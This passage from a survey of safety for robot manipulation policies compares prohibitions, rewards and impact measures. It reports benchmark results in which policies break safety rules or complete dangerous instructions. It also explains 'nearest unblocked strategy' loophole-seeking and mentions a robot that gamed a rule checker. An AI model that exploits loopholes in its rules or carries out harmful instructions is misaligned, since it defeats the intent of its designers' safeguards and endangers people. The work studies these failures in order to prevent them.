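After training, the robot acts only on its learned policy. Hu and colleagues object that this policy has no explicit mechanism for enforcing a boundary, so the robot's behaviour near a glass depends on the network's output. Testing can measure how often the robot touches the glass over a few hundred runs, but it cannot guarantee that the robot will avoid the glass on the next run. Kim and colleagues consider formal guarantees for long manipulation tasks with VLAs an open problem.

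A safety filter can supply the missing check, and *Physical AI* points out that the filter would have less to correct if the policy were trained with constraints. Such training should also make the filter less likely to push the robot into situations it never saw in training. The experiments in *SafeDojo* don't test this combination, because they add the AEGIS filter only to the policy trained by imitation.

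## Prohibitions, rewards and goals compared for safety

The eight cases forbid similar things by different methods, which determine what the robot does at the boundary and how the prohibition tends to fail.

| Case | Prohibition | Representation | Point of enforcement | At the boundary | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion planners | Entering a volume | Boxes, meshes, distance fields | Path search | Planner rejects the path or adds a cost | Hidden object, or a gap between two checks |
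| Surgical robots | Moving the tool outside the plan | Surface placed on a scan | Arm's controller | Arm blocks or resists the hand | Scan doesn't line up with the patient |
| Factory arms | Entering or leaving a zone, or speeding | Blocks with a rule attached | Separate safety controller | Arm stops | Hazard moves, or stopping is itself unsafe |
| Rule checkers | An action, or an order of actions | Logical formula or plain-language rule | Task plan | Checker discards the action | Wrong formula, wrong facts or poor judgement |
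| Safety filters | Approaching too fast | Function of the robot's state | Between policy and motors | Filter slows or redirects the arm | Wrong obstacle, unguarded forearm, stuck robot |
| Grasp generators | Touching part of an object | Marked points on its surface | Choice of grasp | Software discards the grasp or ranks it lower | Wrong part marked, or no good candidate |
| Negated instructions | An object or a destination | Words | Inside the network | No separate check | Robot takes the excluded object |
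| Reinforcement learning | Frequent violations | Penalty or cost budget | Training | Score falls, but the arm keeps moving | Violations that pay, or that fit the budget |

In the first six cases, software checks a path, a command, an action or a grasp against the prohibition. Many failures there begin with wrong or missing information, for example because a knife is hidden, a bone marker is loose or a rule is mistranslated. In the last two cases, software makes no such check while the robot works, so the robot can break the rule even when it has all the information it needs. On NegaBench, π0.5 failed at nearly every negated instruction, although it could follow affirmative ones in the same scenes.

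This is a reason to prefer checked prohibitions to learned ones. It leaves open whether a designer should write prohibitions at all, rather than state only the goal or give the robot a score to maximize.

### Harms that a goal doesn't mention

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a harm that the objective doesn't mention. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over to save even half a second, because the objective doesn't penalise breaking it.

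The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase. But the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify every such disruption in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives scratched furniture and collisions with people as further examples, and argues for a general heuristic against side effects.

A VLA usually receives an instruction that states only the goal, although its training demonstrations may show some caution. Recent benchmarks also measure how safely the robot reaches the goal. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 66 simulated tasks with hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects and no-go zones near table edges. Monitors track force, heat, clearance, the distance between the robot's two arms, and the order of actions. They also record side effects, such as moving an object that the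 robot should leave alone.

The main comparison covers four models. OpenVLA-OFT is a vision-language-action model, RDT and DP are diffusion models, and ACT is a simpler policy trained by imitation.

| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

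One in eight of OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs included a violation, compared with three in eight of ACT's. In one successful run, a robot lifted a pot but spent 62 percent of the time inside a warning margin or past a limit, which a test of only the final state would have missed. Both models did best on tasks with rules about order and worst on tasks with heat hazards, where a few centimetres can matter.

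Policies with much higher success rates also break safety rules. *SafeVLA-Bench* examined fifteen policies that completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, and found violations in 18 to 28 percent of their runs. In a kitchen simulator, 38 to 56 percent of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a different problem, in which the goal itself is harmful. It pairs each dangerous task, such as putting a power bank on a cooktop, with a harmless one that needs much the same movements, such as putting it on a tray. The researchers trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of harmless tasks, then tested them on both kinds. As the models got better at the harmless tasks, they also improved at the dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0 averaged 36 percent success on the harmless tasks and 33 percent on the dangerous ones.

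Across five kinds of task, π0 completed 39.6 percent of the dangerous instructions and 46.0 percent of the harmless ones. Many of its failures on the dangerous instructions were not refusals, since in 61 percent of the dangerous runs it reached a point where harm was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. On a real Franka arm, it handed a dangerous object to a mannequin standing in for a baby in 82 of 100 trials.

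The researchers then added demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot approaches the objects and returns to its starting position. Dangerous completions on the real arm fell to 0.4 percent, and success on the harmless tasks did not drop. This is a large improvement, but the refusal examples apparently covered the same kinds of task as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in twins that were easy to confuse, such as safe and unsafe things to hand a baby. Oddly, the real robot never failed on the baby task after this training.

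On one benchmark, Lyu and colleagues found that stronger models were safer, while on the other, Chen and colleagues found that better-trained models did more harm. Both can be true, because a skilled robot has fewer accidents but is also better at carrying out a harmful instruction. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety requires better perception and control as well as filters. That is plausible, but they didn't test a filter, and their four models differ in more than skill.

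### When the designer forgets a penalty

A reward can include harms as well as goals, but the designer has to remember each harm and weight it sensibly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes handling omissions by having the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the setting the designer had in mind.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the time taken and the number of glasses broken. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour they produce in the design setting. The probability that the designer really wanted weights w is then

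P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃) P(w) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's initial belief, β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done.

Now suppose the designer tested the robot in a kitchen without a phone. No behaviour in that kitchen could damage a phone, so this feature is always zero there, and its weight changes neither w · φ̃ nor Z(w). The written reward therefore gives no evidence about the weight, even though the designer left it at zero.

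Suppose a robot considers reward weights of +50, 0 and −50 equally likely for carrying a dripping mug over a phone, and taking a detour loses 4 points. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward carries the mug straight over the phone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the sampled weights, so it takes the detour, accepting a certain loss of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 50.

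The test used a grid world whose designer had planned for grass and dirt but not lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious one mostly avoided it. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to work out its uncertainty from behaviour planned on the labels instead of the raw sensor readings.

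The cautious robot also avoids harmless or useful things that the designer didn't foresee, such as a pot of gold. It treats anything unfamiliar almost as a forbidden region, so it has some of the drawbacks of a long list of prohibitions.

### Prohibitions that no single reward expresses

Some prohibitions are hard to express as a reward, even when the designer leaves nothing out. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward. In one example, a robot on a grid may choose any direction but must then always move that way.

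Another of their examples has a kitchen version. A robot has to wipe a chopping board and then a counter, and it has a red cloth and a blue cloth. It must not use the same cloth on both surfaces. Suppose the state contains only the surface in front of the robot, and the rewards are:

| Surface | Red cloth | Blue cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Board | a | b |
| Counter | c | d |

No values of a, b, c and d make both permitted plans better than both forbidden ones. The permitted plans earn a + d and b + c, and the forbidden ones earn a + c and b + d, so both pairs add up to a + b + c + d. For example, if each permitted plan earns 10 points, the two forbidden plans earn 20 between them, so at least one earns 10 or more.

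The designer can solve this the way rule checkers do, by adding a fact to the state, such as "the red cloth has touched the board". The example therefore shows a need for memory more than an advantage of prohibitions over rewards.

Limits on average harm raise a deeper problem. Suppose a robot clears tables and is allowed to spill something on at most 5 percent of its trips. A fast policy earns 10 points per trip and spills on 8 percent of them. A careful policy earns 8 points per trip and spills on 2 percent. The designer prefers the careful policy because the fast one breaks the limit.

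Now let the robot toss a coin before each trip and stay idle if it lands on tails, earning nothing and spilling nothing.

| Policy | Points per trip | Spills | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 8% | No |
| Careful | 8 | 2% | Yes |
| Brisk, idle half the time | 5 | 4% | Yes |
| Careful, idle half the time | 4 | 1% | Yes |

Both half-idle policies are within the limit, so the designer now prefers the brisk one. An expected reward can't produce this reversal, because if the careful policy scores higher than the brisk one, it still scores higher when the robot replaces half the trips in each with the same idle time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that constrained Markov decision processes can violate the conditions under which a reward can represent a goal.

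Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can rank policies in the same way as several objectives combined only if the combination amounts to a fixed weighted sum. This rules out maximizing one objective while keeping another above a threshold, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. It also rules out strict priority, in which safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related point about incommensurable values, which can't be traded off against each other. A reward function can't encode such values, for example a designer's view that no amount of saved time justifies cutting someone's hand.

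These results depend on a strict definition, under which the reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly. If only the best policy matters, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward will make it optimal. Skalse and Abate choose the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy in realistic settings. This seems right for safety, since the robot will run an imperfect policy and the reward has to rank better policies above worse ones.

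Skalse and Abate also consider rules about what the robot could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. The safe-stopping rule for humanoids is similar, because it forbids states from which the robot could no longer stop safely. A designer could identify these states for any one environment and penalize them, but a slippery floor or a heavier load changes which states they are. Skalse and Abate proved that no single ordinary reward expresses such a rule in every environment. A fixed forbidden volume has the same weakness, which reachability filters are designed to address.

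### When a large penalty is enough

A reward can reproduce an absolute prohibition if the robot has a way to comply with certainty and the penalty is large enough. Suppose there is a finite set of policies. Let R(π) be the average reward of policy π before penalties and C(π) its average number of violations. If R₀ is the highest reward of any policy that never breaks the rule, the penalty p must satisfy

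p > (R(π) − R₀) / C(π)

for every policy π that sometimes breaks it. The best policy then never does.

If a shortcut gains 4 points per run and touches the glass once in 100 runs, the penalty p for touching it must exceed 400 to outweigh the gain. If the shortcut touches the glass once in a million runs, p must exceed 4 million. Discounting can raise the required penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 200 steps after the gain counts for only 13 percent of its penalty, so the penalty must be about 7.5 times as large.

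*Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds that the size of penalty needed depends on discounting, on how the system moves and on any extra rewards that guide learning. A very large penalty may make the robot explore poorly or make the calculations numerically unstable, so the paper recommends the smallest one that is large enough. Unlike using a planner that rejects forbidden paths, finding that penalty requires the designer to know what the robot could gain by breaking the rule and how often each policy would break it, which is usually unknown before training.

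The method also has shortcomings in principle. A very large penalty makes the robot refuse a task if every way of doing it carries some risk. A penalty also can't, in general, reproduce a limit that allows some harm, as the table-clearing robot shows.

### Gaps, conflicts and paralysis

A list of prohibitions can leave out the same harms as a list of penalties. For example, the rules for handing over the mug of coffee protected the wine glass but not the phone behind it.

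Rules that work well separately can conflict. Suppose a kitchen robot must never put a knife down within a child's reach and must never hold a knife within a metre of a child. If a child runs up while the robot is carrying a knife past a low table, the robot breaks the first rule if it puts the knife on the table and the second if it stands still. It may not be able to back away quickly enough. The designer can rank the rules, but has to foresee the conflict to rank them well.

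Strict rules can also prevent a robot from doing its task. Almost any movement near a glass carries a tiny risk of touching it, so a rule that allowed no risk would forbid almost any movement there. Designers avoid this by setting a margin or an acceptable probability of contact, which means accepting some of the risk that an absolute prohibition appears to exclude.

Sometimes a robot cannot do its task without causing some harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. If every route crosses the rug, a hard rule against dirtying it makes the delivery impossible. A penalty is better for minor harms like this because it lets the robot weigh a dirty rug against the value of delivering the box.

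### The closest act that nobody forbade

A planner can obey every rule and still do what the rules were meant to prevent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that prefers some act X and a designer who adds a penalty meant to exclude X. The AI may then choose X′, the most similar act that doesn't trigger the penalty.

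Suppose a robot has to deliver a mug as quickly as possible, and a wine glass stands in the way. The robot knocks over the glass, so the designer adds a rule against that, then another when the robot finds a new shortcut.

| Rule added | Fastest permitted method | Time | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Push the glass aside with the hand | 5 s | Falls |
| The robot must not touch the glass | Push it aside with the mug | 6 s | Falls |
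| Nothing it holds may touch the glass either | Drag the placemat under the glass | 8 s | Falls |
| The robot must not touch the placemat | Carry the mug around the glass | 9 s | Stands |

The shortcuts resemble one another because they all save time by clearing the direct route. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour probably scored highly before the ban, so the closest permitted behaviour may score almost as well and be just as dangerous. The same applies if the designer changes the reward instead of adding a constraint. In the example, the glass stays intact only because the planner had no fourth shortcut.

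The problem depends on how widely the robot searches. A factory arm that repeats a fixed program won't discover the placemat, but a task planner with a large library of actions might, and so might a policy that practises millions of times in simulation. Robots already satisfy rules in unintended ways. In the Safety Chip tests, the robot had to switch on a coffee machine before picking up a book, and the checker counted touching the machine as switching it on.

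### Allowed contacts and held objects

The simplest fix is to apply each rule to everything the robot moves. Applying the forbidden volume around the glass to both the arm and the mug blocks the first two shortcuts. Motion planners already include held objects in their collision tests, and some safety filters do too. But the robot can still drag the placemat from outside the volume.

A list of allowed contacts goes further. For this task, the designer might allow only the following:

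- The fingers may touch the body of the mug.
- The mug may touch the table.
- The mug may touch the person's hand.

Every other contact the robot causes counts as a violation. This rule blocks all three shortcuts without mentioning the glass or the placemat, and it stops the robot from bumping into the phone. It doesn't stop coffee from dripping onto the phone, because the list covers only contact between solid objects.

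The allowed list also mistakenly omits contact between the robot's fingers and the person's hand. The fingers may brush the hand during the handover, and the robot would then have to stop. Omissions from an allowed list usually just interrupt the task, so they are safer than omissions from a forbidden list, which leave something unprotected. However, a user who is tired of interruptions may start allowing too much.

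Listing the allowed contacts or movements works well when a designer can predict them, as in cutting a planned volume of bone. It works much less well for a task like "tidy the kitchen", where the robot may have to touch almost anything.

### Measuring the robot's impact

Another approach is to forbid or penalize the harm itself, however the robot causes it. "The glass must not move" would rule out all three shortcuts. The robot then needs to predict the effects of its actions, because by the time a sensor detects the glass moving, it may be too late to save it.

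If the robot must keep the glass in place, it also has a reason to stop the person from drinking. Amodei and colleagues describe this problem for any penalty on differences from the initial state of the world, because the robot will resist changes made by other people.

One proposal is to compare the robot's effect with what would have happened if it had done nothing. If a person would have taken a drink either way, the robot loses no points for it. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot in the middle of a task, since suddenly letting go of a heavy box is not passive. The comparison also depends on how the software describes the world. A spinning fan counts as unchanged if the description records only that it is on, but as constantly changing if it records the position of each blade.

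A robot could also avoid positions from which it could easily do damage, such as standing in a room full of electronics with a bucket of water. A careless definition can also backfire here, since a robot that loses points for being able to break a vase might break it at once to remove that ability.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards a robot for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A robot that breaks a glass can't serve wine in it later, so it loses reward. The method compares the robot's behaviour with a baseline policy so that the robot has no reason to interfere with other people. The approach is more flexible than requiring every action to be reversible, which would stop a robot from cracking eggs for an omelette.

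Such measures could protect the phone even if nobody had listed it. But most enter the reward as a penalty, so the designer again has to choose a weight. If the weight is too low, the robot breaks the glass to save time, and if it is too high, the robot won't make the omelette.

### Asking the user

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions from the robot to be important for correcting mistaken rewards, because the robot's uncertainty indicates what to ask about. A robot unsure whether it may carry the mug over the phone could ask. A robot that only avoids unfamiliar things would never learn that this is sometimes allowed.

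Asking the user helps only if the robot can detect when it needs to ask. Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language model as a judge that could stop dangerous tasks. It flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, which include throwing away valuables. The user's answer matters most for property hazards, because only the owner knows whether an old ring is rubbish. The judge also flagged a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category. A robot that relied on this judge to decide when to ask would often interrupt the user about safe tasks, yet would throw away valuables without asking.

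### What has been tested on the same tasks

Many of the arguments above compare whole approaches, while experiments usually compare two versions of one system.

| Comparison | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a formal checker or in the prompt | Same household tasks, in the Safety Chip tests | Assumes correct facts about the world |
| Explicit rules or costs | Same simulated arm tasks, in *STeP* | Compares versions of one system |
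| Cost limit or fixed penalties | Same simulated homes, in SafeVLA | Covers only the penalties tried |
| Planner's hard constraint or imitation of safe paths | Same hand-avoidance tasks, in LIBERO-Safety | Planner had exact geometry |
| Harmless demonstrations with or without refusals | Same tasks, by Chen and colleagues | Dangers resemble those in training |
| Literal or uncertain reward | Same maps, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Grid world, not a robot arm |
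| Allowed or forbidden lists | Argument | Depends on how complete each list is |
| Prohibitions or impact measures | Argument, with toy tests of impact measures | No direct comparison on an arm |

The first four comparisons favour an explicit constraint, though in the fourth the planner also had much better information. The results on reward expressivity are proofs about which preferences a reward can represent, and don't measure how often a robot with a well-chosen penalty would break a glass. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument rests mainly on reasoning about optimizers, and how often robot arms would find such loopholes is unknown.

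Kim and colleagues, in their survey of manipulation safety, separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. They find limited evidence for safety measures built into policies and few safety benchmarks designed for manipulation. A direct test of goals, rewards and prohibitions would use the same robot, cameras and tasks throughout. The robot would receive only the goal in the first version, a carefully tuned reward in the second and enforced prohibitions in the third. The researchers would also need to include some hazards that neither the reward nor the prohibitions cover, and count damage to those separately.
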